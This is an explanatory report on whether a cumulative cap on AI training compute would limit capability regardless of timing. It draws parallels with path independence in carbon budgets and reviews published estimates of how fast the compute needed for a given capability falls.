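# Cumulative compute budgets for AI training: does it matter when the compute is spent?

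## What is a cumulative compute budget, and what would make it path-independent?

A cumulative compute budget is a cap on the total number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train artificial intelligence over a whole period, for instance from now until 2040. The idea is modelled on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit before warming passes a chosen level. A carbon budget can be a single number because warming depends almost entirely on total emissions rather than on their timing, a property called path independence. Compute may not have this property, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. A budget held back for a few years might therefore produce a more capable AI system than the same budget would today.

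### Training compute and effective compute

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, its parameters, while the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in FLOP ("floating-point operations"). Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten thousand of these chips a year at full speed.

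For standard dense large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies that must count their compute under the EU's AI Act apply this rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and get 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest models now use far more. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading ones at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

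Developers spend this much because more compute tends to give a better model. According to scaling laws, the error in a model's predictions falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute, data and parameters grow together. Performance on particular tasks improves less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A cap on capability therefore has to specify how capability is measured. Below, K stands for capability on some chosen measure that rises with compute.

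Better algorithms and training data raise K, as more compute does, and researchers usually express their effect in units of compute. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute for a given set of methods. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency multiplier, A, which is the number of FLOP with a reference year's methods that one FLOP with current methods replaces. Effective compute is A × C, where C is training compute. If A is 10, a run of 10^25 FLOP with current methods reaches the same capability as a run of 10^26 FLOP with the reference year's methods.

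Training compute is like the fuel a car burns, the efficiency multiplier is like its kilometres per litre, and effective compute is like the distance it covers. If cars improve every year, someone with a fixed store of fuel gets further by waiting for a better car.

The same improvement shows up either as less compute for a fixed capability or as more capability for a fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for both among released models, by identifying later models that match an older one on less compute and later models that beat an older one on about the same compute. A carbon budget doesn't have to account for anything like the second effect, because better engineering does not make a tonne of carbon dioxide more potent.

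According to an estimate quoted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), compute grew by seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over ten years, and the gain from algorithms was more than four orders of magnitude. Multiplied together, these gains increase effective compute by at least eleven orders of magnitude.

A does not include falling chip prices. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing lets more actors afford a given run but does not change how many FLOP a given capability requires. A budget in dollars would therefore loosen every time chips improved, while a budget in FLOP loosens in this way only through A.

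Effective compute is an imperfect measure because it depends on the test used. A method may be worth four times the compute on one test and twice the compute on another. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now, partly for this reason and partly because outsiders cannot easily check it. The Epoch AI post adds that treating A as a single number means assuming that the old and new curves are parallel. If a new method helps large runs more than small ones, A depends on the size of the run as well as on the date.

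### Limits per run, per year and in total

A per-run threshold limits the compute of any single training run or model, or attaches duties to models above the limit. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless shown otherwise, which brings extra obligations but no ban. *Article IV* of a draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a limit on each AI system separately, and "global" refers to where the rule applies rather than to the world's total compute. Per-run thresholds don't limit the number of runs, so a thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP, totaling 10^27, would stay within the limit of *Article IV*.

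Calendar-based limits restrict how much developers may do in a given year or other short period. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposes keeping the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58 percent, until 2050. For comparison, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Nardo's proposal is modeled on the 2°C climate target, but it limits a growth rate rather than a total. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) comes closer to a budget. Under its proposal, a regulator would cap the compute available to all high-stakes training runs within a given period, and developers would trade permits. The paper leaves open whether developers could save unused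 permits for later periods and borrow from future ones. If they could, the separate caps would merge into one cumulative budget. If permits instead lapsed at the end of each period, the regulator would keep control over when the compute is used.

A cumulative compute budget sets a single limit, B, on the total compute developers may use over the whole period. They may use it early or late, in one enormous run or many small ones. The schedule is how they spread it over time and across training runs and experiments. None of the proposals above fixes B and leaves the schedule up to developers.

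The word "cumulative" also needs a scope, because current usage covers quite different sums.

In the AI Act, cumulative compute means all the compute that goes into one model. *Recital 111* lists pre-training (the long main phase of training), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (later adjustment of the trained model). This is still a per-run threshold. It stops a developer from splitting one model's training into stages and declaring each separately, but it does not add up compute across models. The Commission's guidelines also let developers leave out exploratory research whose only product is what the staff learned, and such research is one of the main ways A rises.

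A developer's total includes more than training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it as E + C, where C is training compute and E is experimental compute, which is spent on research to find better methods. They reconstruct this total for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, leaving out the compute used to serve customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log all its computing in one database, so that outsiders could see what share goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Their scheme needs much of the same accounting as a developer-level budget, but it limits a share of the company's compute, so a company that doubled its stock of chips could double its research compute without exceeding the limit.

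The world's total training compute is the nearest counterpart to a carbon budget. Below, B means this total unless a developer is named. The parallel is still loose, because the climate responds to the sum of everyone's emissions, but compute used in separate training runs doesn't combine into one larger model. If ten companies each train a model with 10^26 FLOP, they use 10^27 FLOP in total, but none of them has a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

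### The formal condition

Let c(t) be the rate at which developers spend FLOP at time t, and let the period run from 0 to T. A schedule that uses up the budget satisfies

∫₀ᵀ c(t) dt = B.

Let B be the total compute budget and K the highest capability that any AI system has reached once the whole budget has been used. The budget is path-independent if, for every value of B, K is the same under every schedule. K is then a function of B alone, K = G(B), and a regulator who knew G could choose a capability limit and calculate the matching budget. Path independence does not determine when developers reach K. Developers who use the whole budget in the first year reach K that year, and those who spread it over a longer period must end up at the same K.

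Exact equality is unrealistic in practice, and climate scientists do not require it. *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* (Seshadri, 2020) treats warming as a function of three variables that change together: cumulative emissions, the fraction of them still in the air, and time. On this definition, warming is path-independent if the change in cumulative emissions accounts for almost all of the change in warming.

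Seshadri writes only about greenhouse gases, and nobody seems to have published the same test for compute, so applying it here goes beyond what any author cited here claims. A rough counterpart would treat capability as a function of A and the compute spent so far, and check whether changes in A contribute little. In the ten-year figures above, they contribute a lot, four orders of magnitude against seven. This counts against path independence but does not rule it out, because A may itself result from the compute spent. If every schedule with the same total compute also led to the same A, capability would still be path-independent despite A's large contribution.

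Path independence requires the outcome to depend on the cumulative total in the same way for every schedule, but that relation can be curved. Warming is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions, and popular accounts often give this as the reason carbon budgets work. Proportionality does imply path independence, but Seshadri shows that a budget doesn't need it.

This helps the case for a compute budget, since nobody expects capability to be proportional to compute. Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time, and model it as a function of effective compute, F(A × C). They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods barely change within a family, so A stays nearly fixed. On logarithmic scales, time horizon plotted against compute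 was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families and some levelling off at the top. This suggests a power law. It also gives some support to using one function F for different methods, although Whitfill and colleagues do not regard two families as decisive. A budget can still work when F is curved, so any problem would come from its input, effective compute.

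### Two readings of capability

The formula F(A × C) describes one model, but a budget covers many training runs over many years. There are two simple ways to extend the formula to all of those runs, neither of which comes from Whitfill and colleagues.

On the largest-run reading, capability depends on the best single run:

K = F(max A × C),

where the maximum is over all training runs, each with its own compute C and with the A of its own date. Smaller and earlier runs leave no trace. This fits a developer who trains each new model from scratch. It also fits the common habit, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes, of counting only the final pre-training run when estimating a model's compute.

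On the total-spending reading, every operation counts, weighted by the efficiency of its time:

K = F(∫₀ᵀ A(t) c(t) dt).

On this reading, no compute is wasted. That fits a world where each model builds on earlier ones, either by starting from their parameters or by learning from data they generated. Developers have moved some way toward this. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two readings, and how much carries over from one run to the next is an empirical question.

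Suppose methods stopped improving, so that A stayed constant. On the total-spending reading, the integral becomes A × B, and the budget is path-independent for any F. On the largest-run reading, the budget is still path-dependent, because capability depends on how the compute is divided into runs, though not on when they happen. A single run of 10^26 FLOP gives F(A × 10^26), while the same budget spread over ten equal runs gives F(A × 10^25). A cumulative cap would still limit capability to what a single run using the whole budget could reach, but most real schedules would fall well short of that limit.

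Suppose A rises with calendar time. On the total-spending reading, moving a small amount of compute δ from an early date t₁ to a later date t₂ changes the integral by δ × (A(t₂) − A(t₁)). This is positive whenever methods have improved in between, so K rises even though the total B is unchanged. On the largest-run reading, postponing the largest run has the same effect. Both arguments assume that A rises regardless of how much compute anyone uses. If A grew only through experiments that drew on the same budget, it would stop growing when the developer stopped computing.

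Suppose a developer has 10^26 FLOP left in the budget and can spend them today or in three years. Does the cap allow the same AI system in both cases?

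## Why does a carbon budget hardly depend on when the carbon is emitted?

A tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) emitted in three years' time warms the planet almost as much as a tonne emitted today, once the climate has had a couple of decades to respond. A carbon budget works because two slow effects roughly offset each other. Oceans and plants gradually take CO2 out of the air, so an old emission traps less heat than a new one. But the ocean takes centuries to warm through, and it has had more time to warm in response to an old emission.

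### From a temperature limit to a budget

The transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE) is the warming per unit of total CO2 emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a central estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 (GtCO2). Many climate papers instead give the mass of the carbon alone, in billion tonnes of carbon (GtC). A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so the same TCRE is about 1.65°C per 1,000 GtC.

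If TCRE is constant, dividing the warming still allowed under a temperature limit by TCRE gives the carbon budget. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, relative to 1850–1900. To calculate the budget, they start from the 2016–2025 average of 1.24°C and allow another 0.10°C for future warming from causes other than CO2. That leaves 0.16°C below a limit of 1.5°C. Dividing by TCRE gives around 360 GtCO2, counted from the middle of the decade. Humanity had already emitted 213 GtCO2 of this by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost reduce the budget by another 7 GtCO2. These rounded figures leave about 140 GtCO2. The published estimate is 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2026, for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. At the 2025 rate of 42 GtCO2 a year, that would last a little more than three years.

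The allowance for other causes of warming is a weak point. Depending on how far the world cuts methane and other non-CO2 emissions, the budget could be around 200 GtCO2 larger or smaller, which is more than the entire remaining budget. So any single figure for the budget depends on an assumption about emissions that the budget does not cap. Path independence applies only to the warming from CO2 itself.

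TCRE is also only roughly constant. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps less additional heat than the one before, which on its own would make warming level off as emissions add up. MacDougall and Friedlingstein, in *The Origin and Limits of the Near Proportionality between Climate Warming*, find that the ocean offsets this by becoming less able to absorb heat and carbon as warming proceeds. In their analysis, the two trends keep TCRE nearly constant up to about 2,000 GtC. This explains why warming plotted against total emissions is close to a straight line, but not why fast and slow emissions follow the same line.

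### The warming from a single pulse

One way to approach that question is to follow a single batch of CO2. Let f(s) be the warming that one unit of CO2 causes s years after its release. If the effects of separate batches simply add up, warming at time t is

T(t) = ∫ E(τ) f(t − τ) dτ,

where E(τ) is emissions at time τ. Avakumović, in *Carbon Budget Concept and its Deviation Through the Pulse Response Lens*, points out that a carbon budget would be exact if f jumped to its full value at once and then stayed there. The constant would come out of the integral, leaving T equal to TCRE times total emissions, whatever the schedule.

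The warming caused by a given amount of carbon changes somewhat over time. In FaIR, a simple climate model, a pulse of 1 GtC causes no warming at first. The warming peaks at about 0.0017°C after 17 years, then declines slowly to a steady level. Recent emissions are therefore causing less warming than they eventually will, and emissions from one or two decades ago are causing slightly more.

This integral has the same form as the total-spending reading of capability, ∫ A(t) c(t) dt. The weight on a tonne of CO2 depends on how long ago it was emitted and soon levels off, but the weight on a FLOP is the efficiency multiplier at the date when a developer uses it, which has no obvious reason to level off.

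### MacDougall's cancellation

In *The oceanic origin of path-independent carbon budgets*, MacDougall (2017) looked for a physical explanation of the shape of the pulse response by switching off part of a climate model. CO2 in the model's air rose at a constant rate, between 1 and 5 parts per million (ppm) a year. In one set of runs, the extra CO2 trapped heat as usual, but the model's oceans and plants absorbed none of it. The budget for 2°C of warming was then 17 percent larger when CO2 rose by 5 ppm a year than when it rose by 2 ppm. With the carbon cycle switched on, the difference was 0.3 percent.

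The 17 percent comes from the ocean's uptake of heat. When CO2 rises quickly, the deep ocean has had little time to warm, so it draws heat away from the surface more effectively. The surface is cooler at any given level of CO2, so it takes more CO2 to reach 2°C. The carbon cycle must have a nearly equal and opposite effect.

MacDougall built a much simpler model to find that effect. It has two parts:

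- **Warming.** T = F / (λ + κ), where F is the extra heating from CO2, λ is the extra heat that the Earth radiates to space per degree of warming, and κ is the heat that the ocean takes up per degree.
- **Emissions.** Total emissions are proportional to C_A + C_O, where C_A is the carbon added to the air and C_O is the carbon added to the ocean. The model assumes that land absorbs a constant share.

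TCRE is warming divided by total emissions. For a given level of CO2 in the air, F is the same on every path, so TCRE varies only through the product (1 + κ/λ)(C_A + C_O). Multiplied out, this is

C_A + C_O + (κ/λ)C_A + (κ/λ)C_O.

Paths that double the CO2 in the air over different lengths of time, t, all have the same first term, C_A. The model treats both heat and carbon as diffusing down into the ocean, so κ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t and the carbon stored in the ocean, C_O, grows in proportion to √t. These changes cancel exactly in the last term. Of the remaining two terms, C_O is smaller on a faster path and (κ/λ)C_A is larger.

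Suppose each of these two terms equals 1 on some path. On a path that takes half as long, C_O falls to 0.71 and (κ/λ)C_A rises to 1.41, so their sum rises only from 2 to 2.12, or 6 percent. TCRE changes by an even smaller percentage because the other two terms stay the same. Faster emission leaves less carbon in the ocean, which raises the warming per tonne emitted, but it also makes ocean heat uptake more efficient, which lowers that warming.

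The cancellation works well only if the two terms are of similar size. They are equal when

C_A / C_O = λ / κ.

The left side is the ratio of emitted carbon in the air to emitted carbon in the ocean. The right side is the ratio of extra heat that goes to space to extra heat that goes into the ocean. MacDougall found no fundamental reason for these ratios to be close, and calls their closeness "a coincidence unique to CO2". The left-hand ratio is about 1.5 for CO2. It is about 4 for nitrous oxide and 99 for methane, because about 80 percent of the nitrous oxide and 99 percent of the methane held in the air and ocean together is in the air.

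Observations are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. MacDougall uses them to estimate the carbon ratio at 1.5, with a range of 1.3 to 1.9, and the heat ratio at 2.5, with a range of 0.45 to 10. The central estimates are close enough to give near path independence, but the range for heat is so wide that the real ratios may be too far apart. The explanation also treats ocean mixing as diffusion. After the first 20 years of a simulation, this approximation fits ten climate models well, though the fit may partly reflect how those models represent mixing. The most detailed models have less diffusive oceans, and MacDougall expects carbon budgets based on them to need some correction for timing.

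### Seshadri's timescale condition

Seshadri (2017), in *Origin of path independence between cumulative CO2 emissions and global warming*, gives an explanation that relies less on luck. It uses the three variables already described: cumulative emissions (M), the fraction of them still in the air, or airborne fraction (r), and time (t). Over a short interval, the change in warming is approximately

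ΔT ≈ (∂T/∂M)ΔM + (∂T/∂r)Δr + (∂T/∂t)Δt.

The first term has to dominate.

Comparing the terms in M and r is easy, because the extra CO2 in the air is simply their product, M × r. A 1 percent rise in M therefore adds as much CO2 to the air as a 1 percent rise in r. What matters is which of them changes faster in percentage terms. Seshadri measures this with two timescales:

τ_M = M / (dM/dt) and τ_r = −r / (dr/dt).

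The first is cumulative emissions divided by the current emission rate, or how many years it would take to double the total at that rate. The second does the same for the decline in the airborne fraction. A short timescale means rapid change. The effect of r on warming, relative to the effect of M, is about τ_M/τ_r, so the condition is

τ_M / τ_r ≪ 1.

A further factor accounts for the ocean's delayed response to past changes, but Seshadri shows that it is close to 1 and does not change the condition. In the 2017 paper, τ_M must also be short compared with a "damping timescale", which describes how strongly deep-ocean warming affects the surface. This requirement matters less for CO2, because a stronger deep-ocean response makes warming more sensitive to M as well as to t.

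According to Raupach (2013), in *The exponential eigenmodes of the carbon-climate system*, cumulative emissions have grown by about 1.89 percent a year since 1850, which makes τ_M about 53 years. Between 1959 and 2011, the airborne fraction of cumulative emissions averaged 0.41 and changed little. Even a 5 percent drift over those five decades would make τ_r about a thousand years and τ_M/τ_r about 0.05.

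A short-lived gas fails the test. Suppose that factories emit such a gas at a constant rate for a century. Its concentration soon stops rising, because the gas breaks down as fast as the factories release it. Cumulative emissions keep growing, so the airborne fraction falls at the same percentage rate, and τ_M/τ_r equals 1. Warming then depends mostly on the current emission rate and little on total emissions. Seshadri says in lecture slides that path independence would likewise fail for CO2 if it behaved like methane.

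The condition can also fail for CO2. As emissions approach zero, M stays large while dM/dt shrinks, so τ_M grows without limit. If emissions fell to a tenth of their present rate, τ_M would become about ten times as long. MacDougall likewise expects path independence to weaken as emissions approach zero, because the ocean then has time to absorb a lot of carbon and the two terms no longer match. This is a problem for climate policy, since most plans for meeting a carbon budget end with a long decline to zero. A separate property of the climate limits the problem: temperatures change little after emissions stop. Avakumović cites a comparison of models in which the change over the next 50 years ranged from −0.36°C to +0.29°C.

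MacDougall and Seshadri disagree about other gases. MacDougall expects no equivalent match for them at present emission rates. Seshadri thinks cumulative accounting could work for gases that last several decades in the air, provided their emissions began recently, because M then grows quickly relative to its size. The disagreement may be about how precise a budget needs to be. In MacDougall's runs without a carbon cycle, all the CO2 stayed in the air, so the airborne fraction never changed and τ_M/τ_r was zero, yet the budget still changed by 17 percent. Seshadri's condition on the airborne fraction seems to be enough for a rough budget, but reducing the error to 0.3 percent also requires MacDougall's coincidence.

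### Tests with the total held constant

The most direct way to test path independence is to emit the same total on different schedules and compare the warming. In *Path independence of climate and carbon cycle response over a broad range*, Herrington and Zickfeld (2014) ran 24 scenarios in five groups, with totals from 1,275 to 5,275 GtC. Some schedules were extreme. In the "pulse" scenarios, all the remaining carbon entered the air by 2010. In the "overshoot" scenarios, cumulative emissions exceeded the total, and carbon removal later brought them back to it.

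Faster emission caused faster warming at first, but peak temperatures within each group were nearly identical, and temperatures converged after emissions stopped. By the year 3000, the largest regional difference between the pulse and slow scenarios for 5,275 GtC was only about 0.2°C, compared with average global warming of 8.9°C.

Other outcomes depended more on timing. Sea level rise from the expansion of warming water differed for centuries between emission schedules, because it depends on how long the extra heating has lasted. The peak weakening of the Atlantic's overturning circulation depended strongly on the emission rate. A carbon budget can therefore limit warming, but the same total emissions can lead to different results on other measures.

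Herrington and Zickfeld also found that TCRE was lower at higher emission rates and declined once the total passed about 1,500 GtC. They mention a study by Krasting and colleagues in which TCRE was lowest at present-day emission rates and higher at both slower and faster ones. Models evidently differ in the direction of the remaining path dependence. Herrington and Zickfeld, MacDougall, and MacDougall and Friedlingstein all used the University of Victoria's model, so their results are not fully independent.

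Winkler, Myneni and colleagues used a more detailed model, in which forests spread and vegetation changes, in *Carbon system state determines warming potential of emissions* (2024). They simulated emissions of 1,200 GtC on four schedules (constant, exponentially rising, rising then falling, and falling steadily from a high start), each over both 100 and 200 years. The table gives the warming when emissions end.

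| Schedule | Over 100 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.85°C | 1.78°C |
| Exponentially rising | 1.86°C | 1.82°C |
| Rising, then falling to zero | 1.94°C | 1.72°C |
| Falling steadily to zero | 1.89°C | 1.63°C |

The full spread is 0.31°C, about a sixth of the warming. Much of it is the difference between 100-year and 200-year schedules. The 100-year runs differ by at most 0.09°C, no more than repeated runs of some schedules do. The 200-year runs differ by up to 0.19°C, and the two schedules that end at zero emissions have the least warming, as expected if path independence weakens when emissions slow down.

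In the 200-year runs, 47 percent of the emitted carbon was still in the air at the end of the exponentially rising schedule, compared with 30 percent at the end of the steadily falling one. Early emission on the falling schedule had given forests time to expand and absorb carbon. The rising schedule left over 50 percent more carbon in the air but caused only about 12 percent more warming, mainly because the ocean was still taking up heat quickly. Winkler and colleagues conclude that ocean heat uptake offsets only part of the path dependence. They do not think this invalidates TCRE, but they estimate that it could widen the uncertainty range by about 20 percent if other models behaved the same way.

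In all of these experiments, a researcher picked the schedules in advance, so other schedules might show a larger effect of timing. Avakumović used an optimisation program to search for the schedules with the most and least warming in a given year. Each schedule had to emit 416 GtC between 2020 and 2070, without removing CO2 or changing annual emissions by more than 1 GtC from one year to the next. When emissions also had to reach zero by 2070, the largest gap found was about 0.025°C, or 1.5 percent of total warming. When emissions could still be high in 2070, the gap was about 0.095°C, because schedules could put emissions in the last few years, before their warming had developed. The gap faded away after emissions reached zero.

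These gaps are much smaller than the one Winkler and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. Avakumović used a model without their detailed treatment of forests and varied only the emissions after 2020, over 50 years, whereas Winkler and colleagues varied the entire history of emissions over up to two centuries. Avakumović's setup is closer to the choice of how to use the rest of a carbon budget over the next few decades. On present evidence, timing changes the result of such a choice by a few percent, perhaps somewhat more if forests respond as strongly as they do in Winkler and colleagues' model.

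### Why the historical record is weak evidence

Past warming has risen roughly in proportion to cumulative emissions, and it is tempting to treat this as proof of path independence. Raupach shows why it isn't. Consider a quantity x, such as the amount of a gas in the air, that emissions f add to and that decays at a rate k:

dx/dt = f − kx.

If emissions grow exponentially at a rate r (here a growth rate, not the airborne fraction), then x settles into growing at the same rate and equals f/(r + k). Cumulative emissions are f/r. Dividing one by the other gives

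x / cumulative emissions = r / (r + k),

which is constant. The amount in the air is then proportional to cumulative emissions, however quickly the gas decays.

If a gas decays at 10 percent a year and its emissions grow at 1.89 percent a year, the amount in the atmosphere stays at about 0.16 of cumulative emissions for as long as the growth continues, and a graph of one against the other is a straight line. But if emissions stop, most of the gas is gone within two or three decades, while the cumulative total stays the same. The proportionality therefore depends on emissions growing steadily, and a different growth rate would change the ratio.

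CO2 emissions grew close to exponentially from 1850 to 2011, so the historical record cannot separate the two explanations. *Origins and implications of the relationship between warming and cumulative carbon emissions*, a conference abstract, states that exponential growth broadly explains the past relation but not the future one, and that warming will depend more on the emissions path. In Raupach's own projections, warming still stays roughly proportional to cumulative emissions after exponential growth ends, because several nonlinear effects offset one another. The case for carbon budgets therefore rests much more on physical models, which researchers can run with many emissions schedules, than on the historical trend.

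Training compute has also grown roughly exponentially, and there is only one history of it. Raupach does not discuss compute, but the same caution applies. If spending and efficiency both grow exponentially, capability will follow a smooth curve when plotted against cumulative compute, even if the same compute budget would produce much more capability when spent a few years later. Finding out whether it would requires measuring how the compute needed for a fixed level of capability changes from year to year.

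## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

By most published estimates, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 20 every year. If it falls by a factor of 3, the efficiency multiplier, A, triples every year. These estimates are imprecise, and the true rate could lie outside the range. Researchers estimate the rate either by fitting lines through the models that reach a fixed capability with the least training compute, or by fitting a statistical model that relates capability to compute and date.

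### Lines through the cheapest models

A line fit starts with a capability level, such as a particular test score. The researcher finds the first model to reach that level, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The researcher then plots the compute used by these models over time, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a line. The slope of that line is the rate of progress.

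Suppose three models set such records exactly a year apart, using 10^25, 2.5 × 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP. The logarithms are 25, 24.4 and 23. With three evenly spaced points, the least-squares slope is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them:

(23 − 25) / 2 = −1.

The compute needed falls 10× a year, which is a slope of −1 in orders of magnitude. Leaving out the third model would change the slope to −0.6, or 4× a year, and leaving out the first would change it to −1.4, or 25× a year. Real fits often have only a handful of points, so a single model can change the answer this much.

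*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher for MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, fits lines of this kind to models from 2023 to 2025. It measures capability with an index that combines several tests. The median slope across capability levels is 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusts more is about 60×. As a check, Scher compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen family released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the compute, which works out at 40× a year. After taking other studies into account, Scher expects about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

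The answer also depends on which developers are included. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the smallest model that scored at least 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of their data, the compute required fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, or about 6× a year. When they included small developers, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000, or about 60× a year.

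### Statistical models of compute and date

The second method uses all the models in a dataset, not just the record-setters, but has to assume a formula. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts results from 38 tests on a single capability scale, uses

K = k ln C + b,

where k is how strongly capability responds to training compute and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, K stays the same when ln C falls by Δb/k. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

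Estimating k is hard because compute and methods improved together, so simply comparing old and new models doesn't show how much each contributed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead compares large and small models trained with the same recipe. It had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The resulting estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

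Using the three families separately gives estimates of 5×, 4× and 20×. The last comes from Llama 3.1, which has the lowest k. A low k attributes less of past progress to compute and more to better methods. Estimating k from all models at once gives only 2.7× to 3.5×, but this k is probably too high because it includes some of the effect of better methods. A regression on compute and release date together gives 20×. All these estimates use much the same data.

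Whitfill and colleagues apply the same logic to time horizons, which have doubled about every seven months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.19 a year. Within a model family, a 1 percent increase in compute raises the time horizon by about 0.454 percent. This implies that effective compute grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.19/0.454, or 2.6 a year. After subtracting the growth of actual training compute, they attribute the remaining 1.265 a year to better methods, which is a factor of exp(1.265), or about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 2× to 37×.

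The most commonly quoted figure is older and comes from Anson Ho and colleagues. Their paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), measured how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This is a fall of 2.7× a year (interval 1.8× to 6.3×), usually rounded to 3×. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

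The table compares the main estimates. The last column shows how long the compute requirement would take to fall tenfold at each rate.

| Estimate | Method | Fall per year | Interval or range | Tenfold fall takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | 25 months |
| MIRI | Line fits | 16× (median) | 2× to 30,000× across capability levels | 10 months |
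| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model, k from model families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families | 15 months |
| Same | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) | 9 months |
| Same | Line fits | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across capability levels | 12 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model, time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) | 22 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Ho's best guess from all the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 12 months |

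Mertens and colleagues estimate from 809 models that progress shared by all developers multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between their first period (late 2022 to late 2023) and their last (mid-2024 to early 2025). This is about 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of those periods. But the whole gain had already occurred by the middle period. Either progress comes in bursts or the data are too noisy to show progress over a few quarters.

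No estimate from later in 2026 seems to have replaced these. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists its work up to September, has no newer figure for the overall rate. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites a range of 3× to 60× a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2× to 6×, from a 2024 study.

### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is that developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute. With so little data, accidents of timing can look like enormous progress. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. A more plausible explanation is that Grok 4 used a lot of compute for what it could do.

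Developers also differ in skill, but the 2024 study assumed that they all had equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the estimated rate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the statistical model attributes some of the methods' effect to the data, and the estimate is too low. If good methods let developers use less data, the estimate is too high. In simulations with a true growth rate of 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between quality of methods and amount of data produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93 percent.

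Whitfill suspects that the 2024 figure is too high. The exponent for how much extra data helps is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 study. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so it could be nine times too high. The correction applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so 3× a year would become about 1.1× a year. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Estimates that take k from a single model family avoid part of the problem, and the one that Whitfill later co-wrote is 3.5×. That makes the full ninefold correction look unlikely, although the choice of developers in the sample can still distort the result.

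The 2024 study left out post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. According to one estimate that Epoch AI lists, early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10× the compute on some science and maths tests, so the 2024 figure may now be too low. But developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses, and an estimate that includes the gains from post-training but not its compute will be too high.

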